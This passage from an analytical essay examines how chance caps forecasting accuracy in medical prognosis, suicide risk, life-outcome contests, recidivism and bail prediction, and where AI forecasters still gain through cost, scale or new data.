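People tend to underestimate how quickly the risk of an event adds up over time. Someone who gives a 5% chance for both the next 5 years and the next 25 makes an error of about 0.03 Brier points on the 25-year forecast, which a simple program could correct. But the person may not know whether 5% was right for the first 5 years, and the program may not be able to check it.

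There is little other evidence about forecasts this far ahead. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes a study for the funder Open Philanthropy that found many old forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to score. The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were.

Satopää and colleagues found that combining different people's information improved forecasts most near the resolution date, when more news was available and some forecasters had seen things that others had not. Earlier, forecasters were more equally ignorant, and reducing bias and noise helped more.

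### Which questions have headroom

Forecasts of a close election or a football game between equal teams have little room to improve. Forecasts on questions with an obvious answer also have little to gain in Brier score, though the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of war can matter a great deal to a government.

Forecasts have more room to improve when useful evidence is public but scattered, technical or tedious to collect. Nuclear proliferation seems to be a subject like this, since experts predicted it much better than other well-informed people did. An AI system that knows as much as the experts could outperform a team of generalists, though not necessarily a team of experts.

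When the evidence is secret, a new source of information may improve a forecast more than a better forecaster would. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. According to Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle*, CIA analysts without photographs wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. A better analyst might have thought the missiles more likely, but photographs from one flight could have settled the question.

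Narayanan and Kapoor used elections as their example, and their prediction is most likely to hold for close ones. It is most likely to fail on questions where an AI system could find and read in an afternoon the evidence that would take a team of good forecasters weeks.

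## How chance limits medical prognosis

A diagnosis is a judgment about something already true of a patient, such as whether a lump is cancer, while a prognosis is a forecast of what will happen to the patient. The maximum accuracy of a diagnosis can be close to 100%, because a good enough test could find the answer in the body. The maximum is usually lower for a prognosis, because the outcome partly depends on infections, falls and treatment decisions that come after the forecast.

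AI has already improved some diagnoses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot tumours. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in that group, against 73.8% in the group where two radiologists read every scan unaided. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both. Both groups had the same kind of scan, so the gain came from reading the scans better.

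Even this trial involved some prognosis. It counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of those tumours were probably visible on the scan, but others may not have existed yet, so perhaps no reader could have found them all. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. AI therefore helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer turned up later. Some of the extra cancers would have appeared after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. How much a detected tumour matters depends on how it would have developed.

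Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that a Microsoft system that works through each case step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex diagnoses. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that this was a controlled simulation. The system also chose which tests to order, so it could gather more information.

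### Predicting who will die within a year

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, spends about a quarter of its money on patients in their last year of life. Critics often call this waste. In *Predictive modeling of US healthcare spending in late life*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) asked whether anyone could have known in advance which patients would die.

Researchers used the insurance records of 5.6 million people, including their ages, diagnoses and hospital visits over the previous year. They trained a combination of three machine-learning methods on two thirds of these people and used it to predict the risk of death within 12 months for the rest. About 5% died.

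Einav and colleagues' model ranked people well by their risk of dying within a year (AUC 0.867), but it rarely gave anyone a high probability of dying. Only one person in 20 had a predicted risk above about 25%, and even among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 45% survived the year.

The researchers repeated the exercise for people entering hospital, who are much sicker.

| Group | Died within a year | Deaths with a predicted risk above 50% | Deaths with a predicted risk above 80% |
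|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | 5% | 9% | Not reported |
| Patients entering hospital | 21% | 40% | 3% |
| Patients entering hospital with cancer that had spread | 63% | 82% | 12% |

Even in the last group, where most patients died, the model's predicted probability of death seldom exceeded 80%. Most of the money spent on people in their last year of life therefore went to patients with a substantial predicted chance of surviving.

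### Why a good AUC leaves few sure cases

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. The confidence of a prediction for any one person also depends on how common the outcome is. When 5% of people die, there are 19 survivors for every death. To assign someone a 50% risk of death, a calibrated model has to find a pattern that is 19 times as common among people who die as among survivors. For a 90% risk, the pattern has to be 171 times as common.

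The table shows how this could happen among 10,000 people. The group sizes and the top row follow the Medicare study, and the other death counts are made up to fit its results.

| Predicted risk | People | Deaths | Survivors | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Next 4% | 400 | 130 | 270 | 33% |
| Next 20% | 2,000 | 220 | 1,780 | 11% |
| Lowest 75% | 7,500 | 95 | 7,405 | 1.3% |

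Sorting people into just these four groups gives an AUC of 0.82, and the riskiest group is over 40 times as likely to die as the safest. Yet 445 of the 500 deaths occur among people whose risk was a third or less. If a doctor told everyone in the riskiest group that they would die within the year, the doctor would be wrong about 45 of them.

Einav and colleagues argue that even a much better model would change little. To test this, they moved each prediction a tenth of the way towards what actually happened, which raised the AUC to 0.963, higher than any they had found in published research. Even then, the lowest predicted risk among the riskiest 1% of people was only about 47%.

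This test is weaker than it looks. For people who died, the adjustment can raise a predicted risk above 50% only if it was already above 44%, so it could never have produced many confident predictions. The adjusted predictions are also no longer calibrated, since nobody with an adjusted risk below 10% died. If the model's scores for people who die and people who survive follow two bell curves of equal width, a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.963 would assign a risk above 50% to about 54% of the people who die. The same calculation for an AUC of 0.867 gives 14%, fairly close to the 9% in the study. A model with an AUC of 0.963 would therefore make death much more predictable, but nobody has shown that such a model is possible.

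Some evidence suggests that more data and better models would improve predictions of death only slightly. Einav and colleagues cite studies in which detailed medical records, or doctors' own predictions, added little to what insurance records already showed. *Improving palliative care with machine learning and routine data* describes a study of hospital patients in which machine learning reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.82 for ordinary regression. *Predicting mortality and visualizing health care spending by predicted mortality in Danes*, which follows up the Medicare study, says that death still seems to be largely a matter of chance, even at very high ages. However, these findings show only that improvement has levelled off with existing kinds of data, and new kinds of measurement could still make predictions more accurate.

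### How well doctors predict survival

Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 Chicago doctors how long 468 patients entering hospice care had left to live (*Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*). The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived for between 67% and 133% of the predicted time. By that standard, 20% of estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, an R-squared of about 8%.

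The 20% accuracy rate looks worse than it is. Suppose patients have the same chance of dying every day and live 35 days on average. The guess most likely to count as accurate is about 36 days, but it has only a 25% chance of being right, which requires the patient to die between day 24 and day 48. A forecaster who knew every patient's true risk could do no better, and would be too optimistic half the time.

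The doctors were still much too optimistic. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24 days. A quarter of the patients lived longer than 58 days. A doctor who predicted 36 days for every patient would therefore have been accurate for a little under a quarter of them, about as often as the doctors who had examined them.

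Some of the error came from the doctors rather than from chance. Doctors with the most years in practice were more accurate, and doctors were more likely to be wrong the longer they had known the patient. Christakis and Lamont suggest getting a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less attached to the patient.

Doctors do better when researchers ask for probabilities. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts for 1,833 people with incurable cancer in England and Wales. The table compares the doctors' Brier scores with the score from predicting the overall survival rate for every patient.

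| Time ahead | Doctors' average forecast of survival | Actual survival | Doctors' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 83% | 86% | 0.070 | 0.118 | 41% |
| 30 days | 58% | 60% | 0.169 | 0.239 | 29% |
| 60 days | 43% | 43% | 0.183 | 0.245 | 25% |

On average these doctors were hardly biased, and if anything slightly pessimistic. They could also tell something about individual patients' chances, though less at longer lead times. Stone and colleagues report a much larger improvement of 72% at 30 days, but they seem to have divided the doctors' score by the survival rate (0.603) instead of the base-rate score (0.239).

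Asking doctors for a range may also help. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% of patients like the one they were assessing would live. The answers were well calibrated. The comparison with the Chicago study is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that some of doctors' well-known optimism comes from being asked for a single number.

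### Doctors against simple formulas

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on outcomes such as whether patients would respond to treatment or offenders would reoffend. The formulas generally did at least as well. Grove and Meehl later reached the same conclusion from 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found that formulas were only somewhat more accurate.

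The formulas don't need to be sophisticated. Dawes argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a formula with badly chosen weights can beat expert intuition. One such formula gives every factor the same weight. For example, it might give a patient one point each for being bedridden, losing weight and struggling to breathe, then add up the points. It uses no information the doctor lacks and leaves out everything else about the patient. But it gives identical patients the same score, so it has no judgment noise.

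For diagnosis, however, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that simple rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment, although there were few studies. A likely reason is that doctors can use what they see and feel during an examination to make a diagnosis, and often learn within days whether they were right. A doctor who predicts that a patient has two years to live may never hear what happened.

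Experts can therefore fall well short of the best possible accuracy even when that accuracy is low. The hospice doctors' estimates had an R-squared of about 8%. If the best possible R-squared were 20%, a formula that reached it would explain two and a half times as much of the variation as the doctors' estimates did, but would still leave 80% unexplained.

### What recent AI systems add

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's next diagnosis and how long it will be until it occurs. It bases these predictions on the person's earlier diagnoses and the age at which each one occurred, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Delphi-2M learned from the records of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and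 covers more than 1,000 diseases.

Among people of the same sex and similar age, Delphi-2M's average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Its AUC for death was 0.97, but that isn't comparable with the Medicare model's 0.867 because Delphi-2M updates its forecast after every new diagnosis, so its last forecast before a death often comes during the final illness.

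Shmatko and colleagues also had the model simulate the future health of about 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the diagnoses it generated were correct, compared with 12–13% for a simulation that used only age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. The researchers say chance strongly influences the predictions for any individual.

Delphi-2M was about as accurate as the scores that doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, so its main advantage there is that one model covers many diseases. For diabetes it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar, so new information helped more in that case than a better model. Delphi-2M also learned some patterns that reflect record-keeping rather than health. It predicts a rate of blood poisoning eight times higher for people with any other hospital record than for people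 with none, partly because hospitals make most of those diagnoses and the study lacks hospital data for some participants.

AI can also take more reliable measurements from tests patients already have. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI could improve doctors' ability to predict survival using heart scans*, describes a system that measures how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Its measurements predicted death slightly better than those of experienced clinicians, and the system took two to three seconds per patient instead of about 13 minutes. Because the clinicians had the same scans, the system's advantage in prediction came from measuring more precisely.

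A system called FAHR-FaceSurvival predicts cancer patients' survival from photographs of their faces, a kind of information new to the medical record. It learned from 34,363 photographs. Of the tenth of patients it rated most at risk, 52.5% died within 90 days, against 2.1% of the tenth it rated safest, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI“看相”算出死亡名单，竟应验了一半？* (2026). But doctors see their patients' faces at every visit and may already allow for how ill they look. The figures also don't show how much the photograph improves on a prediction made from the type and stage of the cancer. In *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?*, Schwitzer (2026) calls the idea interesting but not ready for use.

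General-purpose language models can estimate a patient's risk from the same notes that doctors read, so any advantage over doctors has to come from using the notes better. Evidence from 2026 indicates that they come close to doctors on some tasks but do not clearly outperform them.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares how well a ChatGPT model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients with a burst blood vessel in the brain would later suffer a dangerous loss of blood flow. The model was "non-inferior", meaning that the study could rule out that it was worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. But the specialists had to pick one of four risk levels, while the model could give any probability. When the researchers rounded the model's answers to the same four levels, they could no longer show that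 it was non-inferior in the first of three phases. The model mistakenly rated fewer patients as low-risk, but only because it rated more patients as high-risk overall.

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, five of eleven language models matched or beat the average of eight clinicians at sorting 30 written cases by heart risk. An expert panel set the correct answers by applying guidelines, so the study measured how well the models and clinicians followed guidelines, not how well they predicted heart attacks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the panel and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, individual clinicians scored from 0.15 to 0.93. A model could therefore beat many of them just by being consistent. However, some models put patients two risk levels away from the correct one, which no clinician did.

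*Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for the three best language models at predicting death within 28 days from severe pneumonia. The test set had about 120 patients, too few to tell which model was best.

Giving a language model more to read doesn't always improve its predictions. Researchers had reported that models predict better after seeing the notes and outcomes of similar patients, but *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) found that these examples mainly changed how often a model predicted death. If most of the patients in the examples survived, the model may simply predict survival more often.

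### Suicide and the problem of rare events

Suicide is one of the hardest outcomes in medicine to predict. In *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) found 159 studies on the predictive value of demographic factors alone. The same year, the psychologist Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed 50 years of research on all kinds of risk factors and found that the usual predictions were only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time.

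Individual risk factors are too weak to identify who is in danger. *Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* combines 22 studies that followed Chinese university students over time. The strongest predictor of suicidal thoughts was having had them before, which multiplied the odds by 3.4. Anxiety multiplied them by 2.3 and depressive symptoms by 1.9. If a student without earlier suicidal thoughts has a 10% chance of developing them, a student who has had them before has a 27% chance. Suicide itself is far rarer, and a factor of the same strength would raise a risk of 15 in 100,000 to about 50 in 100,000.

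Newer models combine many factors and rank people much better than single risk factors do. In 2018 the psychiatrist Gregory Simon and colleagues used the health records of nearly 3 million US patients to predict suicide in the 90 days after a medical visit. For visits to mental health specialists, the model had an AUC of about 0.86, and the 5% of visits it rated riskiest preceded almost half of the deaths. The improvement came mainly from combining information already in the records. *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction*, which reviews 41 studies, shows that many models still rely on familiar factors such as age and sex.

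A high AUC helps even less in predicting suicide than it did in predicting deaths in Medicare. About 15 of every 100,000 people in the US die by suicide each year. In a group of that size, a model that placed half of those deaths in the riskiest 5% would flag 5,000 people, of whom seven or eight would die. The people it flagged would have ten times the average risk, but more than 99.8% of them would not die by suicide that year.

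That doesn't show that suicide is mostly irreducible chance. People's intentions can change within hours, and they often hide them, so a record from last month may lack the most important facts. More frequent contact with patients could supply some of those facts. It could also prevent some deaths, which would make a model that had correctly identified those patients as at risk appear wrong.

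## How unmeasured events limit predictions of people's lives

People other than doctors also forecast what will happen to someone. Social workers predict which children are in danger, landlords predict which tenants will pay their rent, and judges predict which defendants will come back for trial. Many of the outcomes they predict are years away, so much of what will decide them hasn't happened yet.

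### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of such forecasts used a long-running study of US families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In later rounds, they also questioned the children and their teachers, gave vocabulary tests and recorded what they saw in the home.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a prediction contest called the Fragile Families Challenge in 2017 and described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Participants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, which outside researchers could not yet see. This is easier than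 real forecasting, where nobody can train a model on outcomes from the year being predicted.

A total of 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many of them used machine learning. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best R-squared for each outcome. The last column shows how much smaller the typical error was than it would have been from predicting the average for every family.

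| Outcome at age 15 | Best R-squared | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's school grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver took job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver lost a job | 0.03 | 2% |

The winners were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. This regression beat many of the 160 entries.

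The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. Nearly all the teams failed on the same families. For evictions and job losses, these were mostly the families that experienced the event.

Every team had the same variables and the same 2,121 training families, so a plateau like this doesn't prove that more accurate predictions are impossible. Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

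Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organizers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

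A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (R-squared of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to change slowly, so knowing the situation at age nine helps a lot. Complicated models added little even here. Sex alone gave an R-squared of 0.33 for height, and adding the child's height ranking at age nine raised it to 0.62, matching the best of the thousands of models. Across all the outcomes, the median gain in R-squared over a one-variable regression was 0.01.

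Some of the error comes from how researchers measure the outcomes. Predictions of scales that combine several answers had a median R-squared of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this because random errors in individual answers partly cancel out when the answers are combined.

### What the interviewers found

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction. Each lead interviewer didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

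Lundberg and colleagues divide a forecast's error into irreducible error and learning error, much as the Brier score can be split into unavoidable and avoidable error. For a hypothetical group of all children with identical values on all 12,942 variables, irreducible error is the spread of their grades around the group's average. Learning error is the gap between that average and the algorithm's prediction.

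The algorithm predicted that Bella, a girl from a stable home, would have an average grade of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she got 1.50. If children with the same recorded data averaged 2.80, then 0.26 points of the error would be learning error and 1.30 points would be irreducible. Nobody knows the true average for such children, so the interviews can't provide a real example of learning error.

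Two cases suggest where irreducible error comes from. Bella's father died unexpectedly after the age-nine survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended school online, had a predicted grade of 3.15 but got 1.75. During the term being predicted, he did his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

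Other causes existed by age nine, but the survey data missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school and her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district. She was predicted to get 3.04 and got 3.75. At age nine, Hennessey told interviewers she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer didn't capture that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. She was predicted to get 2.71 and got 1.25.

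These errors are irreducible only if the forecaster is limited to the original survey. Better questions might have identified the people who helped Lola and the problems in Hennessey's home life, and a forecast made when Bella was 14 might have taken her father's death into account. Charles's case is partly a measurement problem, since averaging his grades over several terms would have reduced the effect of his one bad term.

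Stories collected afterwards can also make an outcome seem better explained than it is. Some children lose a parent and still do well at school. We also can't tell how much of the total error such events cause from 40 families chosen largely because the predictions failed. But the interviewers looked for a short list of missing questions that would have made the forecasts much better, and didn't find one.

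Learning error is easier to show with arithmetic. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate effects and their effects in pairs, a model would still have

1,000 + (1,000 × 999) / 2 = 500,500

quantities to estimate from 2,121 families. Adding variables makes this problem worse even as it lowers the irreducible part, so a richer survey of the same families might not improve the forecasts at all.

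### Whole countries of data

Some European governments keep linked records on everyone in the country, so a model can train on data from millions of people. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, which treats a Danish resident's jobs, income, addresses and health records as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Life2vec predicted deaths and aspects of personality better than other models trained on the same data. This shows that the other models had avoidable error, but it doesn't show how much of life2vec's remaining error is avoidable.

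*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PreFer, a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. They first used a detailed survey. A smaller group then used government registers covering about 6 million people, with most records going back to the mid-1990s.

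The organizers scored the models with F1, which combines two percentages: how many of the people who had a child were predicted to have one, and how many of the people predicted to have a child did. A perfect model scores 1.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Share of new parents the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its picks who had a child | 91% | 55% |
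| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |

F1 is usually higher when the event is more common, and 22% of people in the survey had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues matched those rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, only slightly above the register model's. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error. Having data on four thousand times as many people did not make up for the information missing from the registers.

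Much of the difference came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only their answers scored 0.64 on the survey data, and most of the contestants' models scored no higher. When Sivak and colleagues removed those answers from two of the better models, the scores dropped substantially.

Training on more people helped up to a point. The best register model scored 0.59, up from 0.50 with a training sample as small as the survey's, but nearly all of that gain came from the first 100,000 people. Two newer methods, a transformer built on life2vec's approach and a language model trained on written-out life histories, both scored 0.57, just below the winning decision trees.

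Sivak and colleagues also estimated how high a forecaster could score, which the Fragile Families researchers could not do. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions the forecaster knows exactly, and left to chance how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. The best F1 score was 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

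The best survey model, at 0.76, is therefore some way below the simulated ceiling. The real ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, because the simulated people never change their minds, separate or delay trying for a child. The figure for the registers is even less realistic, because it assumes the forecaster knows people's intentions, which the registers don't record. However, medical tests might reveal some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck.

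### Language models and life histories

A language model already has knowledge from its earlier training, so it may need fewer life histories to learn from. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 65,000 people in a German survey, writing out each person's education, jobs, marriages, children and illnesses as text. The model had to predict the next recorded event, and the person's age at the time, from a history cut off at a random point.

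The language model named the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. The language model thus got the age right for 57% of the events whose type it predicted correctly, and XGBoost did so for 26% of its own. The older methods had left a lot of avoidable error in predicting when events would happen, but not much in predicting which event would come next.

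Predicting the next event in a person's life is easier than it sounds, because the task assumes that some event will happen, and some events follow almost automatically, such as the end of military service after its start. A social worker has to judge whether anything will happen at all. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that pretrained models can also use Swedish register histories to predict who will move house.

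So far, larger samples have brought quickly shrinking gains, and they can't raise the ceiling on accuracy. The most valuable variable in the Dutch contest was the answer to a simple question. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who appeared in both sources, so the registers contained information the survey had missed.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

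None of these contests had human experts forecast individual cases. Criminal justice offers a better comparison, because courts in many parts of the US give judges a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending.

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested one such product, COMPAS, which can draw on 137 pieces of information about a person. They recruited 400 people online, without requiring any expertise, and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from a Florida county. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex and criminal record. Participants guessed whether police would arrest each defendant again within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right.

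| Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average participant | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Formula using age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

About 45% of the defendants in the county's data were arrested again, so someone who always predicted no rearrest would have been right about 55% of the time. COMPAS's extra information gave it no visible advantage. Part of the remaining error comes from policing rather than the defendant, because the data count a person who commits another crime without getting caught as not having reoffended.

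In a 2020 reply, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but argued that its conditions made people look better at prediction than they are. Participants were told within seconds whether each prediction was right, as judges are not, and they did worse without that feedback. Algorithms also beat people when both had more detailed information about each defendant, which suggests that people struggled to use the extra facts.

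In some of Lin and colleagues' tests, the algorithms were right almost 90% of the time and people only about 60%. This gap is partly due to how rare the outcome was. Only about 11% of the Florida defendants were arrested for a violent crime within two years, so answering "no" every time would be right 89% of the time. Participants without feedback predicted far too many violent crimes, an error that can be corrected without knowing anything about the individual defendants.

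### Bail decisions in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) asked how much courts would gain from better predictions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Using records of about 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the main risk judges had to consider under state law.

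They then simulated letting the algorithm decide whom to jail. It could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. According to Lundberg and colleagues, the simulated policy also reduced racial disparities.

The algorithm had an AUC of only about 0.71, but a mediocre forecast can still make such a difference. Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a judge, and 150 of them would miss their court date if released.

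| Predicted risk | Defendants | Would miss court if released |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 37 |
| Second highest | 100 | 26 |
| Third highest | 100 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 67 |

These predictions have an R-squared of only about 7%, and even in the riskiest group most people would turn up for court. Suppose the judge jails 250 people, 50 of whom would have missed court. That leaves 100 missed dates and is better than a random choice, which would catch 37 or 38. Jailing the 250 riskiest people instead would catch 37 + 26 + 10 = 73 and leave 77 missed dates, a cut of 23%. Jailing only the 150 riskiest would catch 37 + 13 = 50, leaving the same 100 missed dates as the judge's choice with 40% fewer people in jail.

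How much an algorithm improves on a judge depends on the gap between the judge's ranking of defendants by risk and the best available ranking, not on how far the best available ranking is from perfect. In New York that gap was large. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court, but the judges jailed many people with much lower predicted risks.

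Judges' inconsistency explains part of this. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicted what a judge would usually decide in each case. Following its predictions worked better than the judges' actual decisions, so at least some of the judges' departures from their usual practice made their decisions worse.

A serious difficulty for the simulation is that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Suppose two men have identical records, but one arrives at the hearing with his employer and his family. The judge releases him and jails the other, and the released man later comes to court. An algorithm that uses only the records learns that men with such records are safe to release, and may be wrong about the man in jail.

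Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers knew the outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 and had the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. They could then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what anyone in jail would have done if released. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges.

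This check works only for jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures depend on that assumption. If judges noticed real warning signs missing from the records, the true gains would be smaller.

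## Where AI gains an advantage when accuracy is capped

The New York bail algorithm beat the judges because their predictions were far below the accuracy ceiling. An AI system can't gain much that way against forecasters who are already near the ceiling. It can still gain an advantage by forecasting more cheaply, more often or more consistently, by using information they lack, or by influencing the outcome instead of predicting it.

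### Cheaper forecasts

After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the system read 212 sources and answered 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8. Alexander estimated that a team of human superforecasters would need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

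Most decisions are too small to justify a $20,000 forecast. Suppose a donor is considering giving $2,000 to the project, and a good forecast has a one in ten chance of stopping them from wasting the money. The forecast is worth about $200, so it is well worth buying at $8 but not at $20,000. A donor who pays $8 can also ask about an easier target, or ask again when there is news. Similarly, AIFS-SUBS uses so little energy that weather services can practically run many more forecasts.

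Alexander paid for the forecast and watched it run, so its price and speed are well documented, but its accuracy is harder to judge. A second AI forecaster, from Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, so the cheap forecast was at least close to the superforecaster's more expensive one. The tournaments provide better evidence that AI matches top forecasters, but mostly on questions that resolve within months.

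AI forecasters have almost no track record on stranger and more distant questions. Alexander asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose political movement is working for such a treaty, admits to setting these answers aside, so the low cost of the forecasts was no benefit to him.

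### Many small edges

A small edge becomes valuable when a forecaster can use it thousands of times, as traders do. Astral Codex Ten describes human bettors who spend hours looking for a mispriced prediction market and hours more working out the odds, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

The most dramatic evidence comes from claims by two founders, both of whom have products to sell. One told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which means doubling the money roughly every two weeks. The other claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes both founders, though he allows that the stock-market result could be luck.

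If the Kalshi claim is true, luck is an unlikely explanation. At fair prices, bettors without skill break even on average, so each has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money by 57,000. However, people hear about the winners, and among a million unskilled bettors, as many as 17 could get that far.

When Alexander asked whether the system could do it again, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. If that is right, this advantage shrinks as more people adopt AI, as other trading advantages do when more people use them.

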